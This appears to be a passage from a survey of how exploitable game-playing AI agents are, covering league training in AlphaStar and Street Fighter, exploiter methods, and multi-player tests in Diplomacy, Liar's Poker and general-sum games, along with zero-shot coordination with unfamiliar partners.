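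In most single-agent problems, this noise fades as the agent settles on the best action, but it persists in games where the equilibrium is random, even if the agent's value estimates are perfect. With results of 1 and −1, an agent would need about 10,000 games to detect that an action is better by 0.02, at two standard errors.

Fan and Farina's method, variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO), removes much of the noise by averaging over the actions that players could have chosen later in the game. To do this, a second network estimates the value of every action, and it may see all the hidden information during training. The agent still acts only on what a player is allowed to see. VRPO needs no pool or exploiter, and it keeps a penalty that pulls the policy towards uniform play.

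Fan and Farina measured VRPO's exact exploitability in Liar's Dice and the "abrupt" versions of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, where a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses a turn. It was more than 15% lower than that of every method they compared it with, including PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, which they had tuned well enough to beat the results of Rudolph and colleagues. VRPO needed about 5% more computation. Each method had five training runs per game, so the improvement is unlikely to come from one lucky seed. Fan and Farina note, however, that no general convergence theorem covers either VRPO or PPO with neural networks.

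They also used VRPO to train an agent for no-limit hold'em, which won 33 ± 19 mbb/h over a million hands against the 2022 version of Slumbot. They do not consider this a decisive win. The exact measurements in the three smaller games are better evidence that VRPO makes an agent less exploitable.

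## StarCraft II and Street Fighter: leagues that contain exploiters

The regret proof requires a new best response in every round of training. In a complex video game, the agent could wait days for each one, even if it is only approximate. League training avoids the wait by training the agent and several exploiters together and keeping frozen copies of them all as future opponents. DeepMind developed the method for AlphaStar, which in 2019 became the first program to reach the highest human league in StarCraft II. DeepMind's published tests do not include a new exploiter trained against the finished agent. A 2024 study of Street Fighter ran this test on a much smaller league, and the exploiter won about 94% of its games.

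### Main agents and their exploiters

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is building. An army that beats one kind of army often loses to another, which makes the game non-transitive.

A StarCraft II game takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about $10^{26}$ possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that an agent exploring at random would almost never find a new strategy that works. Every agent therefore starts from a policy that imitates human players, learned from 971,000 recorded games, and is penalised during later training for straying from that policy.

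The league has three main agents, one for each of the game's races (factions with different units). The developers want to make these agents strong, and the agents never restart. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents, which makes them improve quickly, and 50% against frozen copies of every agent in the league, which keeps them from forgetting how to beat earlier opponents. The remaining 15% are against old main exploiters and earlier main agents that they can no longer beat.

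Three main exploiters train only against the main agents. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares them to a friend who practises with a player to expose the player's flaws, not to beat everyone else. When a main exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or after four billion steps, the league stores a frozen copy. The exploiter then restarts from the human-imitation policy so that it looks for a different weakness instead of refining the same trick. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which uses a similar league for simulated football, adds that an exploiter without inherited habits may discover a new style of play. If a main exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games, it practises against earlier main agents, a curriculum similar to the one used to train exploiters against Go programs.

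Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents, so they can miss a strategy that would beat the whole league. Six league exploiters therefore train against all the frozen players. The league stores a copy of a league exploiter when it wins more than 70% of its games against every player, or after two billion steps. The exploiter then has a 25% chance of restarting.

Exploiters don't have to be robust themselves. In games between Protoss players (one of the three races), Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. By the end of the 44-day run, the league contained almost 900 stored players.

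### Choosing opponents by how hard they are

Fictitious play draws opponents equally often from the whole past. In a large league, this wastes many games on opponents that the agent always beats. AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponent $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$(1-x_B)^p,$$

where $x_B$ is the agent's win rate against $B$ and $p>0$ controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents.

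Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of nine opponents but only 10% against a tenth, an exploiter. Its average win rate is still 82%, which hides the problem. Equal sampling would give the exploiter 10% of the games, while $p=1$ gives it 50% and $p=2$ gives it 90%.

The rule pushes the agent to do well against every member of the league, not just on average. But it can waste games on opponents that are too strong to learn from. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league uses the weight $x_B(1-x_B)$, which favours evenly matched opponents. In the example, this would again give the exploiter a tenth of the games.

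Like double oracle with an incomplete pool, either rule protects an agent at most against the league's members and mixtures of them.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues compared several versions of the league in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and ten billion training steps. The table gives each main agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

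| Training opponents | Elo | lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half past versions (hardest most often) | 1,540 | 71% |
| … with main exploiters | 1,693 | not reported |
| … with league exploiters as well | 1,824 | not reported |

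Naive self-play produced a strong agent that could no longer beat some of its earlier versions. Adding past versions as training opponents fixed most of this problem without weakening the agent. Adding exploiters then raised its rating by 284 points, but Vinyals and colleagues do not report whether this improved the agent's worst result against past opponents.

For the leagues with exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues give a different measure, relative population performance. Two leagues play each other, each using an equilibrium mixture of its own agents, and the score is the expected result. It was 6% for main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. They describe this as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only strategies that one of the leagues already contains.

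The Elo ratings have a similar limitation. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so an agent that had trained with league exploiters may have had an advantage against them. Human data affected the ratings more than exploiters did. Without any human data, the agent that reached 1,540 would have scored 149, below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent at 418.

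The best evidence of transfer comes from 17 validation strategies that were not part of the league. The researchers picked these strategies by hand, such as an early attack with flying units, and trained an agent to play each one without using exploiters. As the full league trained, its main agents beat a growing share of these validation agents. The main agents therefore improved against unfamiliar opponents, but none of those opponents had trained to beat them.

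The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Another possible explanation is that the main agents became harder to learn against. Each main exploiter had a limited number of steps to learn to beat a target that kept changing, whereas an exploiter trained after the league finished would face a fixed target and could train for as long as its developers' budget allowed. Vinyals and colleagues did train best responses to a fixed mixture of ten league exploiters, but to compare learning algorithms, not to test the final agents.

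### Matches against people

The final agents played 90 games on Battle.net, the official StarCraft II platform, and won 61. Their ratings placed them above 99.8% of ranked players. They played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches do not directly measure how well an opponent could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

Keeping the agents anonymous was difficult. According to Scientific American, players noticed that three accounts had played the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing for this reason after 50 games.

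In December 2018, before this version of the league, an earlier AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. These results provide little evidence about repeated play because the professionals faced a different agent in every game, so a weakness they noticed in one agent might not exist in the next.

In January 2019, MaNa beat a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do, in a live game. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a forum discussion from the time, attributes the win to MaNa's raids with a warp prism, a flying transport. One commenter observes that the agent responded to the raids in the same way every time, and that MaNa recognised and exploited this.

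In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considers three explanations for the prototype's loss to MaNa. The prototype may have struggled with the camera, it may have had too little training, or AlphaStar may have had the weakness MaNa exploited all along. He favours the first two. The prototype had trained for only seven days, and agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa in December. But he finds the third hard to dismiss, because an agent learns to defend only against tactics that other agents have used, and it is unclear whether any agent in the league had tried MaNa's tactics.

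The January league also lacked the later division into main agents and exploiters. Each agent had its own goal, such as beating one particular competitor, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the December matches. MaNa's win is therefore weak evidence against the later league. That summer, players on Battle.net shared replays of opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. Korzekwa describes some of these opponents trapping themselves behind their own buildings or persisting with failing tactics. After the final version came out in October, MaNa said, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses", but did not name them.

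### A new exploiter in Street Fighter

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the test that is missing for AlphaStar. They used the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. The players choose their moves at the same time, and the agents see only recent images of the screen.

The researchers first trained a policy with PPO against the hardest built-in opponent, then trained it further with each of five methods for two-player games. In independent PPO, two agents learn against each other's current policy. The two-timescale method does the same but makes one agent learn much more slowly. The other three methods were fictitious self-play, PSRO, and a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side of the screen.

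They then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives results for the left-side and right-side agents, separated by a slash. The exploiters' win rates are averages over three training runs and vary by up to five percentage points.

| Method | training steps (millions) | Elo | new exploiter's win rate |
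|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player PPO | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league produced the highest-rated agent by a wide margin. Its rating implies that the league's left-hand agent would win about 95% of games against the right-hand agent from independent PPO. But a new exploiter won 94% of games against the league's agents and 93.5% against the independent PPO agents, averaged over both sides. The independent PPO agents had trained for about a fourteenth as many steps. The league's extra training made its agents much stronger against the other trained agents, but not measurably harder for a new exploiter to beat.

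This weakness did not show up in matches within the league. Li and colleagues show a snapshot from training in which the current left-hand main agent beats every opponent on the right, including the exploiters, except the current right-hand main agent. Anyone looking only at this table would have thought the agent had few weaknesses left.

Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as holding a defensive posture and throwing well-timed low kicks, even though the agents defended themselves when attacked.

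Almost all the two-player methods still did better than single-player training. The single-player agent trained against one scripted program, so it never had to learn replies to moves that program doesn't make. An opponent that also learns will try other moves and punish some of the agent's habits. This probably matters more than the additional training, since independent PPO improved about as much as the league with far fewer steps. But the improvement is small. The single-player agent won about 1% of games against its exploiter, and the league's agents won about 6%.

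The experiment differs from AlphaStar in more than scale. Li and colleagues used no human data, trained on a single server with eight graphics processors and tested only one character. They also gave PPO no incentive to keep its play random. Rudolph and colleagues found that such an incentive matters greatly in games with hidden information, so better settings might have made all the agents harder to exploit. Zihan Ding, one of the FightLadder researchers, presents the same exploitability results in a May 2026 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, and does not report a newer league that overcomes the problem. Angliss and colleagues' Pokémon agents, tested in 2025, did no better against new exploiters, although they were trained by self-play rather than in a league.

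### Why a league can miss a weakness

League training resembles the methods that provably work in small games, but it does not meet the conditions their proofs require. Its exploiters only approximate best responses, and they train against agents that keep changing. After training, the developers use a main agent's latest policy instead of an average over all its policies. AlphaStar's penalty for straying from human play may partly compensate, since it works like the regularisation that stops self-play from cycling.

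The exploiters may also share blind spots. In AlphaStar, they all restart from policies that imitate the same human games and learn with the same algorithm. Main agents get additional variety from rewards for following openings sampled from human games, but according to *TStarBot-X* (2020), the exploiters do not. Because main agents practised many human openings whether or not an exploiter discovered them, it is also hard to tell how much of AlphaStar's success against people is due to its exploiters.

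The case for leagues is still good when the likely opponents are people who play a game or two without studying the agent. The validation strategies and the Battle.net results suggest that AlphaStar could handle a wide range of such opponents. The case is much weaker when an opponent can practise against a frozen copy. In Street Fighter, such an opponent won nearly every game, and nobody has shown that AlphaStar's much larger league would have prevented this.

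### Making exploiters cheaper

Training more exploiters can cover more weaknesses, but it takes a lot of computation. In *TStarBot-X*, which rebuilt AlphaStar's league with less computing power, a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. With shorter periods, an exploiter that restarts may not become competitive with the main agent before its time runs out, and the league then fills up with opponents from which the main agent learns little. *TStarBot-X* therefore adds new kinds of exploiter, including one meant to keep supplying the main agent with opponents of comparable strength.

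Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed up the exploiter's learning by using the main agent's own judgement. Normally, an exploiter may learn only at the end of a game whether it played well. But the main agent is frozen, and its network already estimates how well it expects to do in each situation. After each move that doesn't end the game, the exploiter therefore receives the reward

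$$r-\alpha\gamma\max_a Q(s',a),$$

where $r$ is the game's ordinary reward, $s'$ is the situation the main agent faces next and $Q(s',a)$ is the payoff it expects from action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, and $\alpha$ controls how much the estimate counts.

Suppose a win is worth 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The exploiter loses about 0.06 if the main agent expects a payoff of 6 after the exploiter's move, and gains about 0.06 if the main agent expects −6. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant so that this extra reward is never positive. Otherwise, the exploiter could collect rewards by prolonging the game instead of winning it.

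The method depends on the main agent's evaluation, which may be wrong in exactly the situations an exploiter should find. For example, a reward based on KataGo's estimated chance of winning would have discouraged the cyclic attack until the last few moves. A small $\alpha$ limits the effect of such errors. In Connect 4, against an opponent that looked only three moves ahead, an exploiter that relied entirely on the opponent's evaluation failed to learn, but one that combined a little of that evaluation with the real result learned much faster than an ordinary exploiter.

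Bairamian and colleagues also tested the method in For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, with a league of one main agent and one main exploiter. They compared their exploiter with three others: an ordinary one, an aggressive one rewarded for landing hits, and a defensive one penalized for being hit. An exploiter counted as successful once it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 24 hours, the new method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs. The aggressive and defensive versions produced nine in their best runs, and the ordinary version produced fewer. In a comparison lasting over 100 hours, the new method produced 16 and the ordinary one 13.

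The researchers then had the best final main agent from each of the four leagues play 1,000 duels against one another. The agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the ordinary league's agent, 70% against the defensive league's and 66% against the aggressive league's. The defensive league had produced more exploiters in its best run than the ordinary league had, but its main agent lost 67% of its duels to the ordinary league's agent, so the number of exploiters was not all that mattered. Perhaps exploiters that mainly avoid being hit reveal less about an agent's defence. The football study uses separate offensive and defensive exploiters for a related reason, to test the main agent's defence and attack respectively.

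Bairamian and colleagues call the agent trained with their method the most robust of the four, based on a tournament among agents that had not trained to beat one another. The Elo ratings in Street Fighter came from the same kind of comparison. There, the league's agents rated well above those from independent PPO, but a new exploiter could beat them just as easily.

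## Diplomacy and other games with more than two players or with shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever an exploiter wins, the agent loses. This is no longer true when there are more than two players or when the players share some interests. An exploiter may then gain nothing from an agent that can lose heavily to other opponents, or it may gain a lot without the agent losing anything.

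### Three players choosing heads or tails

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails at the same time. If all three choose the same side, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others.

Random play by all three players is an equilibrium. Against two random players, an exploiter who always chooses heads loses 2 in the quarter of games where both opponents choose tails, and gains 1 in the half where the opponents differ. In the remaining quarter all three match, and the exploiter scores 0. The average is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, and always choosing tails gives the same result. A test with one exploiter and two copies of the random agent would therefore measure an exploitability of zero.

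Against two opponents who always choose heads, the random agent chooses tails half the time and loses 2 when it does, so it loses 1 per game on average. The test misses this because an equilibrium rules out gains only for a player who deviates alone. The agent loses only when both opponents change. If one always chooses heads and the other plays at random, the agent still breaks even.

The two opponents don't have to conspire, or even know about each other's habit. An agent that noticed the habit could switch to heads and stop losing, but no strategy fixed in advance is safe. An agent that chooses heads with probability $p$ loses $2(1-p)$ per game on average to two players who always choose heads and $2p$ to two who always choose tails, and at least one of these losses is 1 or more. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) proves that in some symmetric zero-sum games no fixed strategy guarantees an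 equal share, even if all the opponents must use the same strategy, and concludes that an agent has to model its opponents to secure one. Modeling them may still not be enough against a coalition. If the two opponents secretly toss one coin before each game and both follow it, the agent loses 1 on average whatever it does.

The problem is limited in some games with many players. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) study games that approximately split into separate two-player games, each with a constant total payoff. An example is playing rock-paper-scissors against several people at once with a single gesture. If every near-equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium in each pair, low-regret self-play produces a strategy that new opponents can do only limited damage to. The heads-or-tails game doesn't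 split like this, because whether matching one opponent helps depends on what the other chose.

### One exploiter among six copies in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game about conquering Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. All players write down their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit only if the support matches that player's order exactly. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they must form alliances through their moves. If all seven do equally well, each scores 14.3%.

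*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents the agent SearchBot. It starts from a blueprint network that imitates human players, then searches one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, it scored 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players.

To estimate exploitability, the researchers froze six players and trained the seventh against them, much as learned exploiters are trained in two-player games. SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn, so training against it would have taken too much compute. Instead, they trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot and trained the exploiter against this clone. The exploiter scored at least 42% against six clones and at least 54% against six blueprints.

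Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly far less exploitable than its weaker clone. That is plausible, but the exploiter never played SearchBot, so the 42% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on SearchBot's exploitability.

Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, were also invited to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of each agent. In 35 games against each agent, the experts scored 39.1% against DipNet, an earlier imitation agent, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. The paper concludes that SearchBot is "unexploitable by expert humans".

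Thirty-five games played by two experts are little evidence for such a general claim. Against the blueprint, the experts scored about 8 points above an equal share, while the trained exploiter scored about 40 points above, which suggests that the experts missed many of the blueprint's weaknesses. If they missed a similar proportion of SearchBot's weaknesses, SearchBot could still be quite exploitable.

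Another of the paper's agents, BRBot, plays the best one-turn reply it can find to the blueprint. It scored 69.3% against six blueprints, 67.3% against six DipNets and 43.7% against a version of DipNet trained further by reinforcement learning, but only 11.1% against six SearchBots. As with the S-bots in poker, the counter-strategy carried over to DipNet, which is much like its target, but failed against SearchBot, which is very different.

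### Quick exploiters and better ones

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) compared two exploiters of different quality in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Both look one turn ahead. They sample a few possible sets of orders for the other six players, test candidate orders of their own against these samples, and choose the orders that a network predicts will lead to the best result.

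The quick exploiter considers orders that a human might give and uses a value network from an unrelated training run. The best exploiter the researchers found also considers orders that the agent itself would give, and it uses the agent's own value network.

The table shows how many percentage points above an equal share each exploiter scored against six copies of an agent. The margins of error are about 1 to 2 points. IBR trains each new version against the latest one, while FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 approximate fictitious play.

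| Agent | quick exploiter, 1 sample | quick exploiter, 4 samples | best exploiter, 1 sample | best exploiter, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.8 | 12.9 | 16.0 | 34.1 |
| FPPI-1 | 10.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| FPPI-2 | 2.1 | 14.0 | 22.3 | 41.1 |

With one sample, the quick exploiter gained almost nothing against the IBR agent, which lost heavily to the best exploiter. The ranking of the agents also depended on the exploiter. The quick exploiter made FPPI-1 look about twice as exploitable as the others, but the best exploiter gained most from FPPI-2. As training went on, the quick exploiter gained less and less while the strongest exploit hardly changed, so measuring with the quick exploiter alone would have overstated the agents' progress.

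Anthony and colleagues suggest that resistance to a quick exploiter may still be a reasonable measure of progress towards human-level play, because people could exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. But they warn that copies of a weak agent could pass this test by playing prearranged moves and uniting against any player who deviates.

### Agents that do well only among their own copies

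Something similar happened less deliberately a year later in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, although a learned exploiter won 90.5% of games against it. The next table gives results for the full seven-player game. HumanDNVI-NPU learned with a similar algorithm but started from human games.

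| Other agent | one DORA against six of the others | one of the others against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA from a second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

Six copies of DORA beat any lone outsider by a wide margin, but a single DORA among six copies of another agent gets less than an equal share unless the others are DipNet. It does badly even among six DORAs from a second training run, which used the same method with a different random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run settles on its own equilibrium. For example, two players who want to attack a third must agree on which unit moves and which one supports it. Any choice works if both expect it, but a player who expects a different one gets no support.

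None of these outsiders had trained to exploit DORA. But when a test puts one exploiter among six copies of an agent, the copies have the same advantage of being adapted to one another's play. The exploiter may therefore score low because the copies cooperate well with one another, and its score does not show how one copy would do alone among unfamiliar agents.

An agent's score in Diplomacy can depend heavily on who else is playing. Anthony and colleagues tested each agent against six opponents drawn at random from 15 trained agents. FPPI-2 scored 17.6%, IBR 16.4% and FPPI-1 9.3%. Against six DipNets the order was reversed, and FPPI-1 scored 26.4%, IBR 20.7% and FPPI-2 19.4%.

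However, the 15 agents had not trained to exploit anyone. A more demanding test would train two or more exploiters together against one copy of the agent, fill the remaining seats with unrelated players, and record the agent's score. In the heads-or-tails game, two exploiters trained this way could learn to make the same choice. The three Diplomacy papers report no test with a team of exploiters. One difficulty is the number of possible combinations of players, since the result may depend on how many exploiters there are, which countries they play and who fills the other seats.

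### Solly and an accidental coalition

Solly, the agent from *Beyond Reasoning*, plays Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit occurs in everyone's hidden hands combined. When all the others challenge a bid, the bidder can let it stand, and then wins 1 unit from each of them if the bid is correct or pays each of them 1 unit if it is wrong. In the three-player version, each player holds three digits, each from 1 to 3.

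The researchers trained one exploiter at a time against two fixed copies of Solly. The exploiter gained about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against an early checkpoint saved after 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against later ones. It did about equally well in each of the three seats, and an exploiter with a larger network gained no more. Because the game is zero-sum, when the exploiter gained 0.25, each copy of Solly lost about 0.125.

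This test again used a single exploiter. The paper also reports a game between Solly and two copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Solly had won about 9 units per 100 hands against one o3, but it lost 3 per 100 against two, while one o3 won 15 and the other lost 12.

The researchers compare this to a subtle form of collusion. Both copies of o3 bid by calculating expected values, rarely consider bluffing, and take other players' bids as honest. Each copy can therefore infer a lot about the other's hand from its bids, which helps the copy that bids just before Solly. Neither copy was trying to exploit Solly, just as the two players who always choose heads were not trying to exploit the random agent.

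The researchers call their multi-player tests with language models preliminary and give no margin of error for this one, so Solly's small loss could be chance. They also expect that people who can adapt would easily beat the language models by noticing how much the bids reveal.

### When an exploiter's gain is not the agent's loss

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

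Suppose an agent plays matches of 20 rounds using tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. An exploiter that maximizes its own score will cooperate until the last round and then defect. It averages 3.1 per round, and the agent averages 2.85. An opponent who always defects averages only 1.2, but the agent then averages 0.95. Testing the agent against the exploiter would therefore not reveal how badly it does against an opponent who always defects.

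*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* trained agents against exploiters in the prisoner's dilemma and in matching pennies, which is zero-sum. Its method, DUOS, learns a rule for changing the agent's policy after each match, and trains that rule to maximise the agent's own reward over many matches. This training can produce opponent shaping, which means steering what the other player learns.

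After initial training, each of six more rounds added a new exploiter to a mixture of copies of the agent, other learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each exploiter could see the agent's current policy before every match.

Finally, the researchers trained fresh exploiters against the finished rule and the version from before the six rounds. They measured exploitability as how much more an exploiter earned than a reference player did against the same rule. The reference player was an equilibrium player in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

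| Game | exploitability before | exploitability after | runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | 10 of 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | 3 of 5 |

In matching pennies, the improvement carried over to new exploiters and to opponents built by other methods. Before the six rounds, DUOS lost to three agents it had not trained with, by an average of 0.020, 0.092 and 0.199 per round. Afterwards it beat them by 0.124, 0.019 and 0.026. This is one of the clearer cases of transfer from exploiter training, although the exploiters may not account for all of the improvement, because the six rounds also gave the rule 1,200 training steps beyond the original 800 and a wider range of other opponents.

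In the prisoner's dilemma, the change in exploitability was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the change in the agent's tournament score, from 2.16 to 2.18 per round.

The same study found that in the game of Chicken, one agent can earn more than another despite being much more exploitable. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Each earns 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4.

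A rule trained on Chicken had an exploitability of 0.885 in that game, against 0.020 for a rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma and used in Chicken without changes. Yet the Chicken rule earned more in the tournament, 2.11 per round against 1.81. Much of the difference came from opponents that kept going straight. Against one of these, the Chicken rule gave way and earned 0.98 per round, while the prisoner's dilemma rule mostly crashed and earned 0.11.

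The rule counts as exploitable because giving way also let that opponent collect almost 4 per round. It finished third in its tournament because its rivals gained even more than it did, whereas the less exploitable rule had finished first. Whether giving way is a weakness depends on whether the developers care about the agent's earnings or its rank.

### Opponents who learn during play

An exploiter test usually keeps one side's policy fixed, so it can miss what happens when both sides learn. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS played against a naive learner, which shifts its policy after every match towards whatever would have earned it more against the policy it had just faced. In the last of 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, although DUOS mostly defected.

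They then repeated the experiment with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match. Over all 50 matches it earned 1.15 per round, compared with 0.90 when DUOS kept changing. The extra damage came from how DUOS's policy changed over time, so a test against the fixed policy would have missed it.

### Testing with unfamiliar partners

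In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, so an exploiter that maximises its own reward becomes the agent's ideal partner. Looking for the worst partner isn't helpful either. In a cooking game, for example, a partner who blocks the kitchen door will make any agent fail. Researchers instead test the agent with held-out partners, which behave sensibly but which the agent never met in training.

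Agents that train together can do well with each other and badly with new partners, as joint-policy correlation showed in laser tag. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), this happens because agents adapt to one another in training and see only the situations that their shared habits produce, while a new partner leads them into unfamiliar ones.

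The severity of the problem depends on the game. The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, one of them clearly cooperative, and copies of DUOS from different training runs learned to cooperate about as well as copies from the same run. In Diplomacy, where there are many ways to coordinate an attack, DORA did badly with agents from another run.

A good set of held-out partners should require different kinds of help from the agent. *PopGen* (2026) uses four hand-written partners for each game. In a hunting game, one partner always chases rabbits, which it can catch alone, and another chases only stags, so it scores only if the agent joins in. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests each of 12 held-out partners in both roles, since an agent may cooperate well in one role and badly in the other. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State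 Blocking* (2026) uses partners trained with other methods, which is a stricter test than changing only the random seed.

People can also serve as held-out partners. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested TALENTS, an agent that models and adapts to its partner's strategy, with participants recruited online. Each person played three four-minute rounds on one of three maps, with a different agent each round. The researchers slowed the agents to the speed of an average human player so that they could not score well just by acting faster.

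The study collected data from 119 participants and excluded those who were inactive or failed an attention check. Teams with the TALENTS agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two earlier kinds of agent. Participants also rated TALENTS higher for trust and teamwork than the earlier kind trained as a best response to a population of partners.

This is better evidence of transfer to human partners than a high score with copies of the agent would be. But the participants earned a bonus for performing well, so they had a reason to cooperate. The experiment did not test how TALENTS would perform with a partner who gains by exploiting it.
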